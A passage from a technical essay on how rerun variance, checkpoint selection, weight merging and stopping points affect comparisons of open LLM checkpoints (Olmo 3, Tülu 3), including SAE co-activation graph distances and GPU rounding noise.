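This account is useful, but it doesn't measure training variance. The overnight improvement combined extra seeds with extra training, and the post doesn't separate their effects. Settings also changed between runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report, lists a drift penalty of 0.1 for the first and final 13B runs and 0.03 for the second.

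The post and the repeated-run studies may both be right. Researchers usually repeat a recipe after they have made it work, whereas the OLMo 2 team was still looking for one under a deadline. Most of the repeated runs also used GRPO or a close relative, and Ai2 switched to GRPO only for the later 32B model. An occasional failure can also easily go unseen in three seeds. If one run in five collapsed, three runs would all succeed about half the time. Zheng and colleagues' 18 runs are better evidence, since a failure rate of one in five would leave only a 2% chance of seeing none. Outright failures were apparently common enough at one time to shape how laboratories worked. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* repeats secondhand stories of frontier laboratories launching several seeds at once and keeping only some of them going.

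The one rerun of a released Olmo 3 RLVR recipe is Ai2's repeat of the 7B Think training on its newer system. Ettinger and colleagues say only that performance was similar. The rerun differed in software as well as random variation, including in when the machines generating answers received new weights. A close match would therefore suggest that neither has much effect on the results, unless their effects cancelled out.

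How reassuring the rerun is depends on what "similar" means, because two models could have nearly equal averages and still differ by 5 points on IFEval. The rerun makes it unlikely that the published checkpoint was a fluke overall, but it doesn't show whether the 12.3-point rise in IFEval is typical. A single IFEval score from the second run would be better evidence of that than any number of retests of the first.

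### Movement along one run

Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints are much cheaper to test than a rerun is to train, so it is natural to use them as a substitute. The trouble is that a score can change during training for reasons that every rerun would share. Let *m*(*s*) be the average score at step *s* over many reruns, and *d_r*(*s*) the deviation of run *r* from that average:

$$x_r(s)=m(s)+d_r(s)$$

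Between steps *s*₁ and *s*₂, the score of one run changes by

$$[m(s_2)-m(s_1)]+[d_r(s_2)-d_r(s_1)]$$

Training variance at a given step is the variance across runs of *d_r*(*s*), run *r*'s deviation from the average at step *s*. Movement along one run can exaggerate this variance because it includes the recipe's normal progress. It can also hide the variance. If a run is 10 points above average at every step, its deviation never changes, so movement along the run doesn't reveal the gap.

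Tool use in Hu and colleagues' models shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. They extended GRPO to 64 updates and recorded how often each model used a tool, a behaviour the reward never directly targeted.

| GRPO updates | Full SFT set, tool use (%) | Filtered SFT set, tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 | 58.5 |
| 8 | 12.3 | 36.0 |
| 16 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
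| 48 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 19.1 |

In the full-set model, tool use fell at every measurement. In the filtered model, it nearly vanished and then recovered to 19.1%. Perhaps the model first dropped careless tool calls and later learned to make useful ones, in which case a rerun would follow much the same path. Or the recovery may have started with a few lucky groups, and another run would have stayed near 3%. The data from one run fit both explanations. A tester who compared the SFT checkpoint with the one at step 16 would conclude that GRPO had almost eliminated tool use, but that conclusion would look exaggerated at step 64.

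In the same experiment, accuracy on a single test could change much more during training than between seeds. Between 32 and 64 updates, the full-set model's overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.1%. But its score on WeMath, a visual mathematics test, fell by 6.4 points, compared with a standard deviation across seeds of 1.1 at 32 updates, and its CharXiv score rose by 8.7 points. In one of Li Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, which started from a later SFT checkpoint than their best model, the OSWorld-G score rose from 49.2 to 52.4 in the first 100 steps and fell to 47.5 by step 1,000. Scores within that run varied by 4.9 points, compared with 0.4 between the seeds of their best recipe.

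Nearby checkpoints from late in a run are more informative, because the recipe's average score should change little between them. Pretraining experiments by Heineman and colleagues suggest that someone testing Olmo 3 could use score fluctuations between these checkpoints to see which scores to treat with suspicion, but would still need at least a few reruns to estimate training variance from them.

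## How released checkpoints are selected and merged

Rerunning a recipe shows how much its results vary, but a published checkpoint is seldom a random draw from those results. Developers usually train several candidates and release the one they like best. Sometimes they average the weights of several candidates, so the released model is not the product of any single run.

Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 report and a core contributor to Olmo 3, writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the goal of final training is to "sample many points, by varying training parameters and random seeds," and keep the strongest model. For a new base model, he suggests trying ten learning rates across a wide range, repeating the search within the narrower range that works, and then running several seeds at the best few settings. Developers can average out evaluation noise by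 running more tests, but they can benefit from a training run that happens to turn out well. Lambert warns that the chosen model should be better, not just one that scored well by chance.

This is sensible for anyone who wants a good model. It is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the recipe usually does.

### What Ai2 chose from

For Tülu 3's SFT stage, Lambert and colleagues compared single runs trained with different seeds to model soups, which average the weights of several runs. At 8B, the best soup scored 60.2 and the best single run 60.1. At 70B, the best soup scored 72.5 and the best single run 72.6. They judged the two options comparable and released the best single run at each size.

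The choices behind Olmo 3 are more varied. In the table, midtraining is a short phase of training on higher-quality data near the end of pretraining. Long-context training comes next and teaches the model to handle longer texts.

| Checkpoint | What Ai2 trained | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | five seeds | the best run |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | three seeds | the best run |
| Olmo 3 7B base, midtraining | one run | that run |
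| Olmo 3 32B base, midtraining | two seeds | their average |
| Olmo 3 32B base, long-context training | one run | the average of its last three checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 Think SFT | several learning rates (four at 32B) | a weighted average of two |
| Olmo 3 Think DPO | several learning rates and dataset sizes | one selected checkpoint |
| Olmo 3 Instruct RLVR | runs from two DPO checkpoints | one selected checkpoint |

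For the thinking SFT model, Ettinger and colleagues narrowed the candidates with benchmarks and then asked each remaining one a series of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests". They tried merging only after these tests. The settings for the 7B model list a single learning rate, so they may have merged checkpoints only for the 32B model.

Ai2 started reinforcement learning for the Instruct models from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that did slightly worse but felt better in informal use. A tester who uses the Instruct pair should therefore also confirm that the released RLVR checkpoint descends from the released DPO checkpoint.

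Picking the best run from a sweep over settings selects for both better recipes and lucky runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists six SFT runs of the 7B model on the same data. Three have identical settings, presumably with different seeds, and scored 49.97, 49.74 and 49.59. A run with more epochs and a lower learning rate scored 49.76, which is within their range. Changing only how that run averaged the loss lowered the score to 48.25, and another run with the changed loss scored 48.18. Avoiding that loss setting probably improved the recipe. Choosing the best of the three runs with identical settings only selected a seed, and its score was 0.2 points above the average of the three.

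### The expected best of several runs

Suppose that the scores of *k* runs are independent draws from a normal distribution, and measure each one in standard deviations from the mean. With two runs, *a* and *b*, the better score is their midpoint plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

The midpoint is zero on average. The difference *a* − *b* has a standard deviation of √2. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation *s* is *s*√(2/π), so the average gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13. The better of two runs is on average half that gap, or about 0.56 standard deviations, above the mean.

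With three runs, the gap between best and worst is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. It averages 1.5 × 1.13 = 1.69. The distribution is symmetric, so the best run lies half that distance above the mean, at 0.85. For any *k*, the expected best is

$$c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability that a run scores below *z*. Any of the *k* runs may be the best, and the other *k* − 1 must then all score lower.

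| Runs to choose from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

The advantage grows slowly with the number of runs: doubling from ten to twenty adds only a third of a standard deviation. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoints show an advantage of about this size. The released 70B checkpoint scored 1.1 points, or 0.85 standard deviations, above the average of its three seeds. The 8B checkpoint scored only 0.2 points above the average of its five seeds because those runs varied little.

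The formula is a poor guide when runs occasionally collapse. In the Greek reasoning study, where one of three seeds collapsed, the best run is 2.6 points above the mean but only 0.2 above the runner-up. Choosing the best run mostly avoids the collapsed one. The chosen checkpoint would represent the successful runs fairly, but users couldn't tell from it how often the recipe fails.

### How much of a stage gain selection could supply

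The average score of Tülu 3 405B, excluding safety, rose from 79.0 after DPO to 80.0 after RLVR. The table shows how many points of this gain would come from selection, on average, if Ai2 had picked the best of several RLVR runs from the same DPO checkpoint. It uses the standard deviations from the 8B and 70B SFT seeds as low and high guesses for the spread between RLVR runs.

| Runs to choose from | Standard deviation 0.13 | Standard deviation 1.3 |
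|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

With the low guess, nearly all of the 1.0-point gain comes from the recipe. With the high guess, picking the best of three runs would produce the whole gain even if RLVR had no effect on average. Subtracting the 1.1 points expected from that selection would leave an estimate of −0.1, give or take about a point, which is too uncertain to show whether RLVR helped. The uncertainty remains because the best of three runs still varies, with a standard deviation about three-quarters that of a single run.

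Selection is less likely to explain a large gain than a small one. IFEval rose by 12.3 points between the DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think. For selection to account for the whole gain, Ai2 would have had to choose the best of ten runs on IFEval alone, from a recipe with a standard deviation of 8 points. The RLVR reruns in the previous section mostly had standard deviations of around one point on accuracy.

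Selecting the starting checkpoint for a high score can instead make the gain from training look smaller. The released Tülu 3 70B SFT checkpoint scores about 1.1 points above its seed average. If none of that advantage carries over through DPO, the published gain from SFT to DPO is about 1.1 points smaller than the recipe's usual gain, while if all of it carries over, the gain is unaffected. A pair in which both checkpoints were selected for high scores can therefore overstate or understate the effect of training.

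### Properties that the developers did not select for

Selection affects a property only as far as that property varies together with the selection score. Let *Y* be some other measurement, with a standard deviation of σ_Y across runs and a correlation of ρ with the selection score. If the relationship is linear, a run that is *z* standard deviations above the mean on the selection score is, on average, ρ*z* standard deviations above the mean on *Y*. Choosing the best of *k* then shifts *Y* by an average of

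$$\rho\,c_k\,\sigma_Y$$

An outsider can remove the part of the selection effect that comes from evaluation noise by retesting the released checkpoint on the same benchmark, without training anything. Suppose training and evaluation each contribute an independent standard deviation of 1 point, and a developer releases the highest-scoring of three checkpoints. Single scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41 points, and the highest of the three is on average 1.2 points above the mean. Half of the variance in scores comes from evaluation, so the released checkpoint is on average only 0.6 points better than the mean, and its score on a retest would be on average 0.6 points lower than its original score.

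Selecting checkpoints by their average score also has little effect on any single benchmark. If Tülu 3's twelve or so benchmarks varied independently and by similar amounts, each would have a correlation of 0.29 with their average. Picking the run with the best average out of three would then raise the score on any one benchmark by about a quarter of its standard deviation. At 70B, that is 1.1 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so run-to-run variation would matter more than selection for a claim about that benchmark.

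If a trait has zero correlation with the scores used for selection, the selected checkpoint is effectively a random draw with respect to that trait. This may be roughly true of many habits that model diffing tools report, such as how often a model uses tables, provided nobody considered them when choosing. The correlation can also be negative. Lambert writes that the Olmo 3 team chose a final checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did best on chat benchmarks. If so, the released model's chat scores may understate what the recipe typically achieves.

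Vibe tests are harder to allow for because they favour qualities that nobody recorded as a score. When Ettinger and colleagues compared versions of the Instruct model, their informal testers almost uniformly preferred the shorter, more direct one, and the team accepted lower benchmark scores to get it. The team had also filtered the preference data to limit differences in length. If a diffing tool reports that the DPO checkpoint answers briefly, the finding is correct for that checkpoint, but it is less clear how much of the brevity would return in a rerun without this selection. People notice tone, verbosity and readiness to refuse when they chat with a model, and behavioural diffing is meant to find the same qualities.

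### Why a merged checkpoint can lie outside the spread of single runs

*Model soups* (2022) challenged the habit of picking the best fine-tuned model on held-out data, and showed that averaging the weights of several often gives a better one. The average costs no more to run than a single model. For two runs with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, it is

$$W_{\text{merged}}=\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2$$

where α sets the share of each run. A simple picture explains why the result can beat every model that went into it. Let each run end at a common centre plus a random deviation of its own. With billions of weights, these deviations probably have similar lengths and point in almost unrelated directions. The runs would then lie on something like the surface of a sphere, with none near the middle. An equal average of *n* runs is closer to the centre:

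$$\text{distance of the average}=\frac{\text{distance of one run}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging two runs gives a checkpoint at 71% of the original distance from the centre, and averaging three gives one at 58%. If performance improves towards the centre, the merged checkpoint outperforms every run that went into it. Training another hundred seeds and choosing the best would not produce such a checkpoint, since each new run would also end at the original distance from the centre.

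Four midtraining runs of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B base model scored 51.6, 51.9, 51.5 and 51.9 on a suite of mathematics tests, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 53.9. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the merged model is about ten standard deviations above their mean. That figure is rough, and one of the four runs used three times as much data, but another run of the same kind would be very unlikely to reach 53.9. For the 7B model, three runs scored 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8, and the merged model scored 41.7, which a fairly lucky single run might match.

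For Olmo 3 32B, the models from the two midtraining seeds scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 69.7. Ettinger and colleagues report the gain over the second seed as 1.6 points in their text, but the difference between the scores in their table is 4.3. They saw no similar benefit from merging in early experiments at 7B and kept a single run at that size.

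Merging can also lower a score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares the best single run with an average of three for each of six midtraining data mixes. It concludes that the average always equals or beats the best run, which is true of its general benchmarks, but on one mix the score on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 43.0%, or 35 fewer correct answers. Averaging good models doesn't always produce a good one, and the sphere picture doesn't predict when merging will fail.

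When two checkpoints are compared, merging is part of the training recipe. To rerun a merged SFT stage, a researcher would have to repeat both training runs with new seeds and average them in the same proportions. If they repeat only one, the published checkpoint may fall outside the spread of the reruns, even if every setting matches. Single runs also probably vary more than merged checkpoints would, because averaging cancels part of each run's deviation.

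Merging is less of a problem in a base model, because everyone who starts SFT from the released Olmo 3 32B base starts from the same weights, regardless of how Ai2 made them.

### The stopping point as a choice

Developers also choose when to stop training. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B from step 750, Ai2 continued what Ettinger and colleagues call their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B at step 2,300. They stopped because their computing power was limited, and they note that performance was still improving.

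| Measure | DPO checkpoint | RLVR, step 750 | RLVR, step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

A tester who used the earlier checkpoint would report that RLVR raised the safety score by 3.5 points, and one who used the later checkpoint would report a rise of 18.3 points. Both reports would be correct for the pair tested. Ettinger and colleagues describe most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged between the two steps, apart from a fall on AlpacaEval, so a reader could easily miss the 14.8-point rise in safety.

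A release date and a computing budget determined the two stopping points. Neither is related to whether the score was briefly high at that step, so neither stopping point looks like a peak that Ai2 picked from a noisy curve. Ai2 did choose which run to continue. Luck would raise the published score more if a developer tested every saved checkpoint and released the best. In one of the GRPO runs by Li Chen and colleagues, the choice of step alone could have moved the OSWorld-G score by almost 5 points. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, though, so picking the best of twenty benefits less from luck than picking the best of twenty separate runs.

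The number of preference pairs also sets a stopping point for DPO. Ettinger and colleagues found that performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data, then declined with further training. They tuned the dataset size, so the released DPO checkpoints stop where the developers judged the overall balance to be best. Choosing another reasonable balance would have produced a checkpoint with different strengths.

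### What a release would have to disclose

To correct for all this, an outsider would need to know:

- how many final candidates the developers trained, and how their seeds, settings and data differed
- each candidate's score on every benchmark, and how many evaluations it averages
- how the developers picked the winner, including the questions and answers from informal tests
- for a merge, the ingredients, their proportions and the other merges that the developers tried
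- which steps they tested along each run, and why they stopped

An outsider who has every candidate's scores can correct for selection without assuming a normal distribution, by using the average instead of the maximum. Tülu 3's seed table allows this for a single SFT score at each model size, but not for IFEval or safety. The typical SFT score is 59.9 at 8B and 71.5 at 70B, compared with 60.1 and 72.6 for the released checkpoints.

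Even strict definitions of openness don't require this information. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call a model fully open and sovereign if all the data, weights and computations that led to it are public and free of proprietary dependencies. That definition covers the ingredients of a merged model but not a discarded seed, which contributed nothing to the released weights. Lin and colleagues represent training as a graph that links inputs to outputs, and they note that it can also record alternative recipes applied to the same inputs. The graph could record rejected runs just as easily.

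The most useful disclosure would be the weights of a few rejected candidates. Scores cover only what the developers thought to measure, but with the weights, anyone could test a rejected checkpoint for behavior that nobody had noticed, or compare its internals with those of the released one. For Tülu 3 70B, publishing the checkpoints from the two rejected SFT seeds would have given outsiders three runs to compare instead of one, with no further training.

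## Rerun noise in comparisons of model internals

Benchmark scores are based on a model's answers, but many diffing tools compare activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to each token. Activations depend on the weights, so they will differ between any two reruns, even if the reruns have the same scores. Some change in activations between a base model and its SFT checkpoint is therefore expected. Finding that the SFT checkpoint is further from the base than SFT reruns are from one another is more informative.

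Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for SFT, DPO and GRPO in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained one small model several times with each method and measured every distance the same way.

### Building a co-activation graph

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely mean anything recognizable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list in terms of features that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* by adding up one direction *d_i* for each active feature:

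$$z=f(h), \qquad h\approx\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Ideally, each feature responds to one kind of content, such as web addresses. For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 features, at most 50 of which are active at a time. Other researchers had trained these SAEs on the base model, Qwen3-1.7B. Chen and colleagues applied them unchanged to every later checkpoint, so a given feature always refers to the same direction.

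They ran 500 passages of general text through each checkpoint and recorded the features at the last token of each passage, at layers 14 and 22. The weight of the edge between feature *i* at layer 14 and feature *j* at layer 22 is the average product of their values over the passages *x*:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_x z_i^{(14)}(x)\,z_j^{(22)}(x)$$

The co-activation graph consists of the 10,000 heaviest edges. An edge is heavy if its two features tend to be strongly active on the same passages. Only the 2,000 largest products from each passage count toward the weights. The graph shows which features occur together, but not which ones cause others.

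A toy model shows the arithmetic. It has features A, B and C at the earlier layer and X and Y at the later one, and takes two passages as input.

| | A | B | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passage | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Second passage | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Edge A–X has a weight of (2 × 4 + 0 × 1)/2 = 4. B–X and C–Y each have a weight of 3, B–Y has 2.5, C–X has 1.5 and A–Y has 1. If the graph keeps the four heaviest edges, it keeps A–X, B–X, C–Y and B–Y.

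### Edge-Jaccard distance and the rerun band

The edge-Jaccard distance between two graphs is the share of their combined edges that they don't have in common:

$$D=1-\frac{\text{edges in both graphs}}{\text{edges in at least one graph}}$$

Suppose three SFT runs from the toy model produce these graphs.

| Checkpoint | Edges |
|---|---|
| Base | A–X, B–X, C–Y, B–Y |
| Run 1 | A–X, C–Y, A–Y, C–X |
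| Run 2 | A–X, B–X, A–Y, C–X |
| Run 3 | B–X, C–Y, A–Y, C–X |

Each run shares two of six edges with the base, so its distance from the base is 0.67. Any two runs share three of five edges, so they are 0.40 apart. Every run lost B–Y and gained A–Y and C–X, but the other edge lost differed between runs.

The rerun band is the range of distances between reruns of one recipe. A base-to-trained distance is outside the band if it is larger than all of these distances, as 0.67 is here. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the Greek study, compares this kind of check to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

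### SFT, DPO and GRPO against their own reruns

All the Qwen3 training started from the base model and taught function calling, which means writing a correct command for a piece of software. SFT used LoRA on 900 examples for 29 steps. DPO used LoRA on 398 preference pairs and did not start from an SFT checkpoint. GRPO trained all the weights for 100 to 300 steps.

| Training | Runs | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
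|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5* |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |

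*Includes an earlier SFT run that isn't part of the band.

SFT clearly passes the test. In the earlier SFT run, the distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. Chen and colleagues use that figure only to describe the size of the change, because the six rerun distances come from just four runs, and four reruns can't by themselves give a *p*-value below 1 in 5.

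The distances also show how much of a single SFT diff a rerun would reproduce. On average, an SFT graph differs from the base graph by about 612 edges, counting losses and gains, and two SFT graphs differ from each other by about 362. Two runs disagree on an edge when only one of them changed it. If *a* is the number of changes in each run and *r* is the number of disagreements, the two runs share *a* − *r*/2 changes. For SFT that is 431, or 70% of each run's changes. If a tester listed every edge that changed in one SFT checkpoint, the next run would, on average, fail to repeat about 30% of those changes.

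The same calculation gives 51% to 55% for DPO and about 50% for GRPO. If the base were just another rerun, *a* and *r* would be equal, and the expected share would be 50%.

DPO's distance from the base hardly grew with training, averaging 0.0327 after 12 steps, 0.0329 after 29 and 0.0342 after 60. The runs lie so close to the edge of the band that a tiny shift can move one in or out, and the counts of 3, 1 and 3 follow no pattern. These DPO runs all used the same data order. Chen and colleagues trained four more runs for 29 steps with shuffled data, and none fell outside its band.

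After 29 steps, every SFT run had also moved further from the base than any DPO run, so the two methods can be told apart without using a band. The smallest SFT movement was 0.0571, and the largest DPO movement was 0.0356. But SFT's learning rate was ten times as high, which may account for much of the gap.

The preregistered Llama experiment used a different model and a different family of SAEs. The smallest distance from the base there was 1.7 times the largest distance between reruns. Another check replaced the trained SAE for Qwen3 with random directions, and SFT differed from the GRPO reruns about as clearly as before. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the SAE having learned the right features, although the team tried only one set of random directions.

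Most of this evidence comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. When Chen and colleagues updated all the weights, using the same SFT data and number of steps, the runs ended 0.308 to 0.319 from the base and 0.095 to 0.126 from each other. SFT again passed the test, but the values in the band were around three times as large as with LoRA. A band from LoRA runs would therefore be a poor guide to Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, whose developers trained all the weights.

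Another limit is that the data, nine hundred function-calling examples, is much more uniform than a broad post-training mix. Chen and colleagues accept that their SFT signature may be the kind of trace described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

### The same weights on two types of GPU

In the first version of the paper, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training went from 12 to 29 to 60 steps. Chen and colleagues read this as an effect that grew with training. They later found they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on others.

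Rebuilding the base graph from identical model weights on a newer GPU moved it by 0.0367, about the distance between two reruns. Rebuilding it on the same type of GPU gave exactly the same graph each time. The likely cause of the difference is BF16 rounding, which can reorder edges whose weights are close to the cutoff. When the team rebuilt every graph on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim.

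Rounding may explain the DPO distances as well as the withdrawn claim. Even a slight change in the weights changes how numbers round, so part of the distance between any two checkpoints could be rounding noise. The DPO distances, 0.032 to 0.037, are no larger than the 0.030 to 0.037 that separated graphs of identical weights on different GPUs, and they barely grew during training. Chen and colleagues checked that DPO had moved the graph by comparing its distance from the base with the width of the SFT band, about 0.005, but rounding alone could produce a distance larger than that. Adding tiny random changes to the base weights and rebuilding the graph would show how much distance arises without any learning.

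When comparing a downloaded pair of checkpoints, it is best to compute both sets of activations on the same type of GPU. Otherwise, this kind of comparison can show a difference between two copies of the same model as large as the difference caused by rerunning training.

### Why a distance inside the band leaves the question open

Suppose two runs of the toy model both lose edge B–Y, but one gains A–Y and the other gains C–X. Each run is 0.40 from the base and 0.40 from the other run. Neither is outside the band, yet training removed B–Y both times. Distances alone can't distinguish this from a case where training had no consistent effect and the base happened to be the only one of the three graphs with that edge.

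A simple formula shows how large a consistent change has to be before the band reveals it. Let *c* be the size of the change that all runs share, *s* the typical size of each run's own deviation, and *e* the rounding noise in each graph. If these are independent and distances behave roughly like ordinary geometric ones, then

$$\text{base to run}\approx\sqrt{c^2+s^2+2e^2}, \qquad \text{run to run}\approx\sqrt{2s^2+2e^2}$$

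The first distance is larger only if *c* is larger than *s*. If a recipe shifts every run in the same direction by almost as much as the runs vary, its distances from the base will still look like rerun noise. If *e* is much larger than both, the two distances will be nearly equal whatever effect training had.

The GRPO runs changed the model. Accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89% for the GRPO checkpoint the team tested, and activations moved about 60% as much as they did after SFT. But on general text, the team found no change in the co-activation graph larger than the differences between reruns. The GRPO band is wider than a band from reruns alone would be, because its five runs stopped at different steps and one had an extra term in its reward.

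Chen and colleagues also built the graphs from function-calling prompts, where GRPO's effect should be easier to see. On those prompts, distances between the GRPO runs varied about 25 times as much, and even SFT no longer stood out from the GRPO runs. They therefore call the GRPO result a non-detection. To show that the change was negligible, they would have had to set a threshold in advance and rule out any larger change.

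A more direct approach is to check whether reruns changed the same things, as *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) does for weights. In its experiments, reinforcement learning left many weights unchanged, and the sets of weights it did update overlapped across seeds far more than random sets of the same size would. A change that recurs across seeds is a property of the recipe, even if the runs differ a good deal in other respects.

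### Subtracting what the base model already had

Some studies examine only the trained checkpoint, which can lead to a different mistake. In the GRPO graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the edge weight. Shuffling the weights among the base graph's edges gives a share of about 33%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the GRPO graph's concentration is far beyond chance. A researcher with only the GRPO checkpoint might conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates activity in a few features.

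The base model's share is 42.7%. In their matched-base control, Chen and colleagues measure the same statistic on the base model, with the same SAE and passages, and attribute only the difference to training. That difference is +0.2 percentage points for GRPO and −1.1 for SFT.

The design of an SAE can also produce a false finding. Chen and colleagues at first reported that concentration increases with model size. With the definition held fixed, the share going to the top 1% of all features in the SAE rises from 71% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's SAE has twice as many features, so its top 1% also contains twice as many. When only active features are counted, the share falls from 42.7% to 35.2%.

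Anyone with a released checkpoint pair already has the base model, so this control requires no training. It can't replace reruns, because the remaining difference still comes from one run. It also doesn't remove every other cause. The share was 6.2 points higher in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model, than in its base. Part of that difference may have come from giving a chat model plain text without its chat template.

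### Moved edges without a changed mechanism

An edge can appear or disappear without any change in how the model computes its answers. Chen and colleagues used 4,816 new passages to test whether the computation had changed. They took the layer-14 features that had edges only in the SFT graph, replaced their values with those from another passage, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They did the same for features that had edges only in the base graph, and ran both tests in both models.

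Let Δ(*M*, *S*) be the average movement in model *M* when the features in set *S* are replaced. If SFT had given its own features a new role, they should matter more in the SFT model than in the base, relative to the base's features:

$$I=\big[\Delta(\text{SFT},S_{\text{SFT}})-\Delta(\text{SFT},S_{\text{base}})\big]-\big[\Delta(\text{base},S_{\text{SFT}})-\Delta(\text{base},S_{\text{base}})\big]$$

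A positive *I* would be evidence that the mechanism changed. With graphs of 10,000 edges, replacing the SFT-only features moved the SFT model's output 12 times as far on average as replacing random features that were active about as often. The ratio of the medians was only 3.5, so a minority of passages accounts for much of the average. But *I* was slightly negative, at −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. With 2,000 edges, the test failed a check that the team had set beforehand, because the base-only features had less effect than random ones.

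The negative values are small compared with the movements themselves, which were 0.37 and 0.55 for the SFT-only features in the SFT model. The simplest interpretation is that these features have much the same function in both models. Chen and colleagues stopped using the word "rewiring" for their result.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The SFT graph lacked 138 edges that the base graph and all the GRPO graphs had, and 86 of them led to a single layer-22 feature that responds to numbers, blank space and markup. The causal link was no weaker after SFT, since switching off the features these edges came from raised the layer-22 feature by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The missing edges therefore don't show that SFT taught the model to pay less attention to boilerplate, even though many of them came from features for boilerplate and common function words.

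### The public Tülu 3 checkpoints

Chen and colleagues applied the same measurement to the released 8B checkpoints of Tülu 3, using SAEs trained on the Llama 3.1 base. Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 share a DPO checkpoint, so the pipeline produces two final models from the same starting point.

| Checkpoints compared | Edge-Jaccard distance |
|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.331 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.204 |
| DPO and Tülu 3 (RLVR with PPO) | 0.042 |
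| DPO and Tülu 3.1 (RLVR with GRPO) | 0.094 |
| Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 | 0.097 |

SFT and DPO produce the largest changes. These measurements are sound for the released checkpoints, although rescaling the activations as the SAEs require lowers the SFT figure to 0.303 and barely changes the others.

Ai2 released only one SFT and one DPO checkpoint at this size, so it is unknown how many of these changes a rerun would repeat. The closest substitute for a rerun is the pair of final models, which are 0.097 apart. Neither RLVR step is larger than that. But the two final models were trained with different algorithms and settings, so the distance between them reflects both the change in recipe and run-to-run noise. It also measures variation in RLVR, not in SFT or DPO.

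The Qwen3 results support only a guess about how far apart Tülu 3 SFT reruns would be. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, SFT reruns were about a third as far from each other as from the base. The same ratio would put Tülu 3 SFT reruns about 0.11 apart, well below the 0.331 distance from the base, which makes it plausible that most of the SFT step is repeatable. But 900 examples on a small Qwen model are weak evidence about 939,344 prompts on Llama, and Chen and colleagues warn against judging one recipe by the reruns of another. Even a guess is hard to justify for DPO, because their DPO runs used LoRA on 398 pairs and barely moved the graph, whereas Ai2 trained all the weights on 271,409 pairs.

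The team also wanted to measure OLMo 2 but found no public SAE for its base model. Random directions worked well for Qwen3, so they might substitute for an SAE if the tester only wants to know how far the model moved and doesn't need to name the features.

### Crosscoders, activation differences and other methods

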